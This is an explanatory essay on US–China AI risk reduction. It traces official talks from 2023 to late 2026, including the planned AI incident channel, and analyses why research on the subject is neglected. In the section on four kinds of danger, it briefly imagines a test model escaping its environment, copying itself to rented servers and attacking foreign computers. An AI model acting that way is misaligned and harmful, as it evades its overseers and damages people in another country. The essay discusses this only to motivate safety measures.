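# US–China AI risk-reduction research and the case for dedicated academic training

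## What US–China AI risk reduction means and where the two governments stand

US–China AI risk reduction is the attempt to reduce the dangers from the two countries' AI systems and from their rivalry, without waiting for the rivalry to end. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, so an accident or misunderstanding involving those models is likely to concern both governments. Officials have discussed the subject on and off since 2023. In September 2026 they agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a line to notify each other of AI incidents. A small number of researchers in universities and think tanks study what such arrangements should contain and whether they would help.

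US–China AI risk reduction covers any measure that makes accidents, misuse, misreading or escalation less likely while the two states remain rivals. A measure can qualify without trust between them or a shared view of where AI is going. One example would be advance notice of a military exercise with autonomous vehicles. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measure" for modest steps like this that make each side's conduct easier for the other to predict.

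Arms control is more ambitious than risk reduction. It limits what a state may own or deploy, and it normally needs verification, which means gathering and judging evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 removed no missiles and needed no inspectors. Their 1972 agreement on strategic arms froze the number of missile launchers, and each side counted the other's by satellite. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose AI talks much closer to the hotline. The two governments would hold a modest exchange of technical best practices on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, with no negotiated deal. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. These limits reflect a judgment about what is feasible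 now, and arms control and risk reduction can overlap. If both governments capped the size of training runs because they feared an accident, the cap would be both.

US–China AI risk reduction is narrower than general AI governance, which includes issues such as copyright, privacy and hiring software, where one country's rules matter little to the other. Risk reduction covers domestic rules only when a failure in one country would affect the other, as with safety tests before a company releases a powerful model.

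Research on who is winning the US–China AI competition compares chips, models and engineers. Risk-reduction research uses some of the same numbers to study what could go wrong for both countries, whatever the gap between them. In practice the two purposes mix. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the view of Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, that talks show Washington where China is going with AI, including weaknesses the US might exploit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). If he is right, winning is itself a safety measure and talks are a supplement. But a lead does not protect against an accident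 in the leader's own laboratory or help a ship's captain work out what the other navy's drone is doing.

### Four kinds of danger

Accidents with cross-border effects come first because the new incident line is largely about them. Suppose a model under test at an American company escapes its test environment, copies itself to rented servers in Singapore and starts breaking into Chinese computers. Officials in Beijing would see an attack by American software and have no quick way of learning that officials in Washington were just as surprised. The same could happen with the countries reversed. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, identifies model escape and loss of control as the events both governments would need to know about at once.

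Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic released in April 2026, illustrates the risk of misuse by third parties. Its ability to carry out cyberattacks was unprecedented, and Chow reports that the model raised high-level concern in both capitals. A criminal group with a similar model could attack banks in Shanghai and hospitals in Ohio in the same week. Neither government gains from such attacks, so misuse tends to be the easiest danger to put on a joint agenda, though agreeing to discuss it gets harder once one side suspects the other of sheltering the criminals.

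A military move could be misread if, for example, a naval drone near Taiwan misclassified what its sensors picked up and closed on a foreign warship. The warship's captain would have a few minutes to decide whether the approach was a software fault or an order. People have misread each other at sea for centuries, but even the owner of an autonomous drone may not know why it turned.

The last danger is competitive pressure to cut safety work. When President Trump agreed to the AI alert system in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing takes time, so a government that expects its rival to skip tests has a reason to let its own companies skip them.

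How much talks can help with this depends on what the two governments believe about the payoffs. Leaders who think the danger of an accident is large would probably rather test whenever the other side tests. If both governments have that preference, they face an assurance problem, and credible information about each other's practice might be enough. Leaders who think the danger is small, or that being first is worth almost anything, would rather rush even when the other side tests. If both governments prefer to rush, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and exchanging information does not help without some way to detect and punish rushing.

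### Frontier AI, compute and the three tracks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The set keeps changing, so a rule for frontier models needs something measurable to stand in for capability. The usual choice is compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data:

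training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which the rules of a law or agreement apply. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such thresholds are easy to state but become outdated as better methods let later models reach the same ability with less compute.

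Compute also depends on physical chips, which governments can stop at a border. Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or knowledge abroad, and they cover AI chips because the chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Bessent said that, as of November 2026, the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get under licence. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department moved that month against Chinese firms renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.

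Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its official name for all AI. The term does not mean AI beyond human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese government's own texts still use "AI".

People in the field classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials, who can commit their governments. Track 2 talks bring together outside experts, such as professors and retired generals, who can suggest ideas that no official could. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, with the officials usually attending in a personal capacity. Tracks 1.5 and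 2 rely heavily on academics, so research security rules affect them. These rules are meant to keep foreign states from exploiting academic work, and they include the vetting of students and partners.

### Official contact from 2023 to December 2026

The meetings can be compared by whether each produced a statement, a procedure or a duty. A statement is text that one or both governments publish. A procedure is an agreed way of doing something, with named offices, a schedule or a message format. A duty is a commitment specific enough that the other side could identify a breach.

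| Date and place | Who took part | What it created |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 November 2023, Woodside, California | Presidents Biden and Xi | Statement: governments should talk about AI risk |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | White House and State Department officials; Chinese Foreign Ministry officials | One day of talks, no joint text |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Statement: humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
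| May 2026, Beijing | Presidents Trump and Xi | Agreement to hold government talks, without a date |
| About 20 September 2026, New York | Bessent, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and their trade teams | First AI exchange under the trade consultations; US proposal for an alert system |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Two procedures promised: an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Statements on human control; a general action plan still to be written |

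Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai trace official contact on AI between the two governments to the 2023 summit near San Francisco. Biden and Xi did not name an office or set a date at the summit, and the first talks took six months to arrange.

In Geneva, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The day produced no joint statement, cooperation project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides still called the meeting constructive and said they wanted more talks, but the Biden administration never held a second round. MacCarthy and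 Schonander say the Geneva talks stalled and conclude that each delegation should pair senior officials with real technical experts.

In Lima in November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not cover early-warning software, conventional weapons or cyber operations, and neither government defined "control" or arranged any follow-up. It is still useful because both governments published it, which gives later negotiators an agreed sentence to build on.

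Official talks on AI then lapsed until well into Trump's second term. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Few details followed. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi's September visit to the United States and would be the first on AI under the Trump administration.

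The AI talks took place within a trade negotiation. China's Ministry of Commerce described them as the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, at its eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed an incident alert system to the Chinese side in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, and the talks did not cover export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A day later he told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed on a hotline and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months (Phoenix Television, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). Beijing confirmed the channel only at the end of Xi's state visit.

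The AI talks had moved from diplomats and National Security Council staff to finance and trade officials. This helps because the trade teams meet often and report to leaders who want results. But the AI talks could end if the trade truce collapses, and in September the leaders extended the truce by only two months.

The September commitments on AI are short and appear as item seven in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments agreed to establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wrote "by November", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Agreeing to exchange views doesn't require either side to act on what it hears. The November date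 is the closest thing to an obligation in the whole record, since either government could say whether the other had attended.

The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so negotiations were not yet finished. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship.

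Both sides put off the details until November. A person close to the Chinese negotiating team told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the specifics would come at the next dialogue. The account listed three expected topics: a shared grading of AI risks, including what counts as "major"; the scope and deadlines of incident reports; and a place for more countries in the discussion. Bessent gave a list that only partly overlapped with this one in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that he mentioned the direct channel as already agreed. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who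 would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's fuller French version, *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI to guard against security risks and keep the technology always under human control. Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought some framework, at least a minimal one, would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions, as B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) relayed from Reuters. Euronews' headline the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety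 cooperation* (2026), suggests that China's hope of bringing in more countries had little chance.

Bessent made the most concrete claim about Shenzhen a day later. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. This goes well beyond the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, but so far it is only a statement, based on one official's oral account. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

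It is less clear whether the AI dialogue itself met in November. Describing the trip on CNBC, Bessent mentioned an agreement between the presidents but no separate session, according to Reuters. Brookings scheduled an online discussion for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two governments were moving forward, but its notice gave no results. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. As of 5 December, no delegation list, agenda or outcome document from a separate session appeared to be public. The two governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have held a quiet working-level meeting, but if so, they have published nothing from it that outsiders can use.

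Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the tariff cuts and the trade truce are also up for decision. Even with a push from the leaders, someone has to turn the September promises into working arrangements, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single institution equipped to do it. In both governments, the staff who can evaluate models, the officials responsible for national security and the diplomats who would run the talks work in different institutions.

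## How neglected the research is, and why

Officials who have to settle the details of an incident channel could ask outside researchers for help, if there are enough of them. The usual estimate is that about 100 people worldwide work full time on AI coordination between China and the West, and at least one fellowship was set up in response to that shortage. The estimate dates from 2021 and rests on very little evidence. The field is probably still small, but anyone deciding whether to enter or fund it also needs to know why it is small.

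### What to count

A field is neglected if it gets much less work than its problem deserves. It is easier to measure how much work a problem gets, by counting people, money or publications, than to judge how much it deserves.

The number of people in the field depends on how part-time work is counted. A professor who spends one month a year on Track 2 meetings could count as one person or as a twelfth of one. Full-time equivalents solve this by adding up the fractions, if the professor's employer knows how much time goes to the meetings. Head counts also tend to miss officials, company staff and anyone whose institute has no English website. They can also overcount, because a think tank's "China AI analyst" may spend the whole year on chip smuggling rather than risk reduction.

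Funding for US–China AI risk reduction is hard to measure. Foundations often publish their grants, but they rarely report how much of an AI governance grant paid for work on China. The salaries of government staff and of researchers at state-backed Chinese institutes don't appear as grants. No public total seems to exist, so funding is currently a poor measure of how neglected the research is.

Publications are the easiest to search, and author affiliations show which countries' researchers work together. But much of the field's useful output consists of memos to officials and private notes from dialogues, which no database holds. A search for papers on the US, China and AI also overcounts, because it returns many studies of which country is ahead. Papers appear a year or more after the work starts, so a publication count in December 2026 mostly reflects decisions researchers made in 2024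 and 2025.

### The 80,000 Hours estimate

The figure of 100 comes from 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career guide by a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact jobs. The calculation has two inputs:

people on China–Western coordination < 1,000 × 10% = 100

The 1,000 figure is a best guess at an upper limit for the number of people working full time on AI governance, both researchers and policy practitioners. The 10% is also an upper limit. 80,000 Hours based it on the staff of two organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Partnership on AI. In October 2021, it found that three of their 60 staff, counting affiliates and research fellows, worked on China-related topics.

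Three out of 60 is 5%, which would give 50 people rather than 100. Rounding up to "less than 10%" is reasonable for an upper limit, but multiplying two upper limits only gives another upper limit. The guide nevertheless changes "less than 100" to "only around 100" a few sentences later.

The sample is also tiny. Even if the 60 people had been drawn at random from the whole field, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 1% to 14%, or from 10 people to 140. Both organisations are Western and neither specialises in China, so the sample leaves out the Chinese institutes and American China centres where the share is probably higher. But "China-related topics" is broader than coordination, which pushes the estimate up. "Western" also includes Europe and Britain, so the number for US–China work alone would be lower.

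80,000 Hours calls its numbers rough and says the field is changing quickly. It has since updated other parts of the guide, including a list of Chinese institutes as of 2026, but its estimate is still for 2021. The estimate supports only a rough claim, such as "tens of people, perhaps a couple of hundred".

### A rough count for 2026

Nobody appears to have published a better count. One could build a crude count from the organisations that recent sources name, as long as it separates risk-reduction research from general research on China's AI. One workable rule is to count a project as risk reduction if its main product is a measure the two governments could adopt, or an assessment of such a measure. That rule includes a proposal for an incident form but excludes Georgetown University's translations of Chinese AI documents, Stanford's DigiChina project and Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter,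 although risk-reduction researchers depend on them.

80,000 Hours lists the think tanks and research groups it considers relevant but gives no staff numbers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which clearly passes the test, adds more names through its author list. The table uses an assumed range of 1.5 to 5 full-time equivalents per organisation. The low figure comes from the 2021 finding of three people at two organisations, and the high figure is a guess at the size of a small think-tank team.

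| Group | Organisations | Number | Full-time equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western groups listed by 80,000 Hours | Carnegie Endowment, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Center for a New American Security, GovAI, Brookings, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Center on Long-Term Risk, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 8 | 12–40 |
| Other policy and safety institutes in the paper's author list | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, RAND, Belfer Center, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA | 6 | 9–30 |
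| Chinese institutes listed by 80,000 Hours | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, three Tsinghua University centres, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Intellisia Institute, centres at Fudan and Tongji universities | 8 | 12–40 |
| Total | | 22 | 33–110 |

The lists leave out some groups and people, such as Concordia AI in Beijing and individual professors in ordinary departments. If the true number of organisations is 50% higher, the range becomes roughly 50 to 165 people. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because the 2021 count of three people included work on any China-related topic, and some of the 22 organisations may have nobody working on risk reduction. So the field may well have grown since 2021 but still have fewer than 100 full-time people.

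A count of research on China's AI in general would be much larger. 80,000 Hours says the Chinese institutes alone have thousands of members. The field could look crowded or empty depending on whether the count includes all of them or only people with "US–China AI risk" in their job title.

A proper count would probably take two people a few weeks. They could go through the staff pages of 40 or so organisations in English and Chinese, independently classify each researcher's last few publications, compare their answers, and then ask the organisations to correct the fractions. The result would replace a number that people have relied on for five years.

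### Co-authorship and the attention of 2026

The publication record suggests that the claim of neglect is too strong in one respect. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety authors since 2017, when it overtook Britain. Across all of science, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries.

The co-authorship figures show that American and Chinese AI safety researchers work together, but they provide almost no information about how many people study risk reduction. The main limitation is that co-authorship measures contact between scientists. Two engineers who publish together on making image classifiers more robust are doing AI safety research, but they aren't studying how their governments could avoid a crisis. A large majority of AI safety research by Americans also has no foreign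 co-author, and a paper with authors in several foreign countries counts once for each country. The analysis excludes incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, so the series ends before the first summit discussion of AI and well before the restrictions of 2026.

The Bucknall paper is a small example of this. Of its 22 authors, 12 list an affiliation with a policy, governance or safety institute, and most of the others are from computer science or engineering. None lists a Chinese institution, although the paper is about cooperation between rivals.

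Activity in China has grown. 80,000 Hours cites safety research on frontier systems at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and an association of Chinese institutions for AI development and safety set up in 2024. It also cites a 2025 international dialogue in Shanghai at which Chinese scientists agreed that some AI systems already show a capacity to undermine human control. Some of this is risk reduction, but most is technical safety work or domestic governance.

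Public attention rose in 2026, with three meetings between the presidents and a promised incident channel, but it is much less clear whether academic research grew with it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote in October that international relations scholars had begun to study AI and war but had focused overwhelmingly on narrow AI, meaning systems confined to one domain. The literature seems young, judging by their references. For the claim that Americans have come to see AI as a race, they cite an unpublished paper, an essay in a policy journal and a news column. They also cite collections on AI and international security from RAND in 2025 and Johns Hopkins University Press in 2026, so security scholars are at least moving towards the subject.

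No year-by-year count of papers on US–China AI risk reduction seems to exist. Research prompted by the September summit is very unlikely to have appeared in journals yet, because publication takes time. The best guess is that academic work has grown since 2021, but more slowly than attention to the subject.

### Which causes have evidence behind them

People in and around the field offer many explanations for the shortage. The ranking below is a judgment based on whether each cause came early enough to explain a shortage that 80,000 Hours was already describing in 2021, and whether anyone has shown that it changes what people do.

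| Rank | Proposed cause | When it began | Evidence that it changes what people do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Clearance fears, visas and vetting | Before 2020 | Direct, but for China study in general |
| 2 | AI's late arrival on the summit agenda | Lasted until 2023 | Indirect; the timing fits well |
| 3 | Fewer Americans in China, less language funding | 2020 and 2025 | Well measured; too late for 2021 |
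| 4 | Research security rules | Mostly 2023–2026 | Well documented; too late for 2021 |
| 5 | Belief that cooperation is hopeless or unwise | Long-standing | The belief is common; its effect is unmeasured |
| 6 | Sanctions on research institutes | 2021 | One clear case |
| 7 | Separate university departments | Long-standing | Very little |
| 8 | Cautious funders | Unknown | Almost none |

**Clearances, visas and vetting.** The most direct evidence about career risks comes from *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), published by the US-China Education Trust (USCET), an American nonprofit. Its working group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals in both countries between September 2025 and January 2026. The group found that many American students believed time in China would prevent them from getting a security clearance, which many government jobs require. Agencies that need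 staff with China experience told the group that this fear was making it harder to recruit.

The fear that time in China will hurt a security clearance application may be exaggerated. USCET's director, Rosie Levine, told The PIE News that there is no "clear evidence" that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances, but that many students avoid programmes there out of caution. 80,000 Hours cites Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who has suggested that long stays or close contact with Chinese nationals could make a clearance harder to get. It also offers a counterexample, Matthew Pottinger, who reported from Beijing for years and later became US deputy national security adviser. Approval rates for applicants who studied in China would help settle the question, but no agency seems to publish them.

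The fear also began early enough to explain the 2021 shortage. ChinaFile's *Why Is the FBI Investigating Americans Who Study in China?* (2019) reports that by September 2019, the FBI had questioned at least five Americans who had studied at Yenching Academy, a master's programme at Peking University, to find out whether Chinese intelligence had recruited them. 80,000 Hours recommends Yenching scholarships to people entering this field.

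Chinese researchers also face obstacles. Between May and August 2025, the United States issued 40,034 F-1 visas (the main student visa) to Chinese students, 34% fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to Caixin. Since September 2020, Britain has required security vetting for Chinese postgraduates in AI and other sensitive subjects. Some Chinese police and judicial posts may be closed to people who studied abroad for more than six months.

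China has also denied visas to some American scholars because of the nature of their work, and the US government now officially considers two American academics wrongfully detained there. USCET says incidents affecting American scholars remain extremely rare, but even a small risk of prison can deter people.

All of this evidence concerns the study of China in general, and nobody has surveyed people who considered AI risk reduction and chose something else. The effect on them could be larger than average, because this career ideally combines regular contact with Chinese experts and a period in government, the combination that fears about security clearances discourage most.

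The research is neglected partly because AI came late to the summit agenda. Bucknall and colleagues note that it first became a topic for the two presidents in 2023. Before that, a researcher with a good design for an incident channel had no official talks to take it to. Training also takes time. A student who decided on a doctorate because of that year's Woodside summit could have started in autumn 2024 at the earliest and would finish around 2029 or 2030.

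A few people started before governments took an interest. 80,000 Hours published its first guide to China-related careers in 2018, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019. But governments weren't asking for the work before 2023, so it isn't surprising that the field was small, and the gap after the Geneva talks of 2024 gave newcomers little reason to think that demand would last.

Fewer Americans are studying in China, and there is less money for languages. The fall in student numbers is the best-measured trend. The figures below up to 2024/25 come from *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026) by Open Doors, the standard annual survey of student exchange. The last figure for Chinese students comes from *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026).

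| Academic year | Americans studying in China for credit | Chinese students in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017/18 | 11,613 | 363,341 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 | 369,548 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 | 372,532 |
| 2020/21 | 382 | 317,299 |
| 2021/22 | 211 | 290,086 |
| 2022/23 | 469 | 289,526 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 | 277,398 |
| 2024/25 | Not in either source | 265,919 |
| 2025/26 | Not in either source | 254,458 |

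The number of Americans studying in China fell by 85% between 2018/19 and 2023/24. Americans are still studying abroad elsewhere. The survey's announcement of 16 November 2026 put the total for all countries at 313,824 in 2024/25, up 5%, with a record number in Taiwan. *Should young Americans study in China?* (Ng, 2026) points out that the two columns are not directly comparable, because most Chinese students in the US are taking full degrees, while Americans in China have traditionally gone for language training or a short exchange.

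In September 2026, Xi invited 100,000 young Americans to visit China over five years. This may increase the number of visitors without adding much expertise. China's earlier programmes of this kind mainly paid for introductory trips of one to three weeks, and USCET expects those trips to have no direct effect on the supply of China specialists in the short or medium term.

American government funding has also shrunk. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow’s China Experts*, Levine and Rush Doshi list the programmes that Washington has suspended in mainland China: Fulbright since 2020, the Boren Awards, the Critical Language Scholarship and a language programme for school students. They contrast this with 1968, when the United States set up a formal exchange that sent American specialists to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

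In September 2025 the Department of Education also cut off the Title VI grants, the main federal funding for area studies and foreign languages at American universities, telling grantees that the programmes were inconsistent with the administration's priorities. A letter from members of Congress, the Office of Rep. Beyer's *FY27 Support Language Learning And International Education*, puts the cut at $85.7 million, including a related Fulbright programme. The cut cancelled about 350 grants, more than 1,500 language fellowships and 185 pending research awards. *NewsNet March 2026* (2026), the newsletter of ASEEES, the American association for Slavic and Eurasian studies, reported that grantees could ask the department to reconsider, but that it had already moved the money elsewhere. Congress later restored part of the funding. The damage may still be irreversible, according to an Inside Higher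 Ed report quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026).

These sums paid for the study of every world region, so only part of the loss falls on the study of Chinese. The collapse in exchange can't explain why the field was small in 2021, because someone who was 35 and working on China and AI that year would have been a student around 2008, when it was much easier to go to China. But it could well explain a shortage in the 2030s, and USCET predicts a critical lack of specialists with experience in the country within a decade. In *What is Beijing thinking?*, Seth (2026) describes an existing "major gap" in American language capability.

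US research security rules on academic contact with China tightened sharply in the summer of 2026. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic science, used to approve projects with flagged Chinese institutions case by case. In July it moved to a full ban on work with restricted entities and their employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). Soon afterwards the Pentagon added some of China's most prominent universities to its own list, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

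In August the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties and end "problematic" ones or risk losing their funding. Harvard and MIT were reportedly among them (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *What to Know About the Pentagon’s Crackdown on Universities’ Foreign Research Ties*). By October universities were cutting ties to comply (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). A proposed rule would restrict federally funded collaboration with China more broadly. Critics quoted in China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) warned of a "near-complete decoupling" of the two countries' scientific communities.

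There is a serious case for strict rules. The Center for Research Security & Integrity, a Virginia nonprofit, linked $943.5 million of US government funding to research projects involving Chinese defence laboratories, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Funded $1 Billion in Research With Chinese Labs, Report Says* (2026). The center concluded that existing policies on such partnerships had failed. A government that takes these findings seriously will want universities to check their partners.

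The rules hinder risk-reduction research because they reach well beyond defence laboratories. USCET found that measures designed for science and engineering now impede access to China in every discipline, even though the social sciences raise far fewer security concerns. A Florida law also restricts grants from and partnerships with seven countries, including China. Universities there held back offers to Chinese graduate students while they waited to learn whether the law covered them, according to New York Times reporting cited in ChinaFile's *New Security Measures Curtailing the Study of China Alarm Educators* (2024). Levine and Doshi report that the University of North Carolina withdrew its study programme in China in August 2026, after unclear new federal restrictions had convinced some universities that even undergraduate exchange was too risky.

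Trade restrictions can have the same effect. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been one of the more active Chinese bodies promoting international cooperation on AI safety, but it is on a US trade restriction list. 80,000 Hours warns that working there could limit a person's later projects with American partners.

Most of these rules are too recent to have caused the 2021 shortage. But they could still shrink the field, and might undo the co-authorship pattern that Bucknall and colleagues found. Data for 2027 and 2028 would show whether either has happened.

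**Many influential people believe, in some form, that cooperation is hopeless or unwise.** In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-scale programme to reach artificial general intelligence first, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins. Some scholars think dual-use technology is inherently hard to bring under arms control. Others think cooperation is possible but expect it to leak useful knowledge to a rival. In Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* (November 2026), experts disagreed about whether American science should be more open or more closed to China.

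Nobody has shown that this pessimism affects the size of the field. It might keep people out, or it might attract researchers who want to prove the pessimists wrong. Nuclear arms control had many sceptics during the Cold War and still supported a large research community. If pessimism matters, it probably does so mainly by influencing the people who award grants and jobs, and nobody has documented their decisions.

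In March 2021, China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, which 80,000 Hours describes as Europe's leading think tank on China. The sanctions, a response to European measures against Chinese officials, barred those listed from travelling to China or doing business with it. They were a blow to the people concerned and may have made others more careful about what they publish. But this is a single case involving a European institute, and the dispute was not about AI.

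One possible explanation for the neglect is that a useful researcher needs some machine learning, some Chinese and some knowledge of security policy, which universities usually teach in separate departments. Many people who have tried to do the work find this plausible, but the best evidence for it is indirect. The employers that 80,000 Hours describes want different mixtures of skills: Western think tanks favour Mandarin with international relations or China studies, while Chinese institutes prefer a first degree in computer science or engineering, ideally followed by one in public policy. The complaint by Rendall and colleagues that international relations scholars confine themselves to narrow AI is also consistent with this explanation.

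But the Bucknall paper, with 22 authors, crossed these boundaries, and fields such as climate policy grew in universities with the same departments. No study seems to compare universities that have joint programmes with those that don't. This explanation deserves a better test because it is the one that academic training would address most directly.

Funders have reasons to be cautious. The 80,000 Hours guide to this area warns that well-meant work can do harm, especially when one person acts alone, and says Western companies may avoid engagement with China for fear of bad press. Foundations could reason the same way, but this is speculation. There is no public record of rejected proposals, and the guide tells readers where to apply for money. The only well-documented change in funding is the loss of federal support for language and area studies, a political decision that had little to do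 with caution about AI.

### When neglect is an opportunity

A field may be neglected because people overlooked it, or because they considered it and found nothing worth doing. Neglect makes an extra researcher especially valuable only if its cause doesn't also limit what that researcher could achieve.

The most encouraging cause of the neglect is AI's late arrival on the US–China agenda, which kept people out of the field until 2023 but is largely no longer an obstacle. The promised incident channel still lacks details, so officials now have a practical use for answers. The separation of academic departments may also be a cause, and if so, a university or fellowship could address it.

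Clearance fears and research security rules are different because newcomers face them too, including the NSF's ban. Reading Chinese documents, running crisis exercises and studying Cold War hotlines avoid the problem because they require no restricted partner or long stay in China. Joint technical work between an American university and a flagged Chinese one is a poor prospect while the rules last, even if few people are doing it. USCET would add that a field that studies China only from outside will understand it less well.

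If cooperation really is impossible, the field is the right size or too large. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously. It says one person's work will matter much only if four conditions hold: the person is in the right place at the right time, they have the judgment to push decisions in a good direction, AI carries large stakes, and the coordination problem is solvable but won't be solved without deliberate effort. To illustrate, if each condition had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 6% of the time. 80,000 Hours expects that most people who choose this path will have little impact, but recommends it anyway because the impact could be very large in the remaining cases. A funder can reasonably accept those odds because it makes many grants, but they are harder to accept for a student with only one career.

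The pessimistic view is also more convincing for some questions than for others. A limit on training runs works only if each side believes the other is complying, while a contact list for incidents can work without that trust, as long as both sides would rather call than guess. So it makes little sense to judge the whole field worthwhile or not because it is small.

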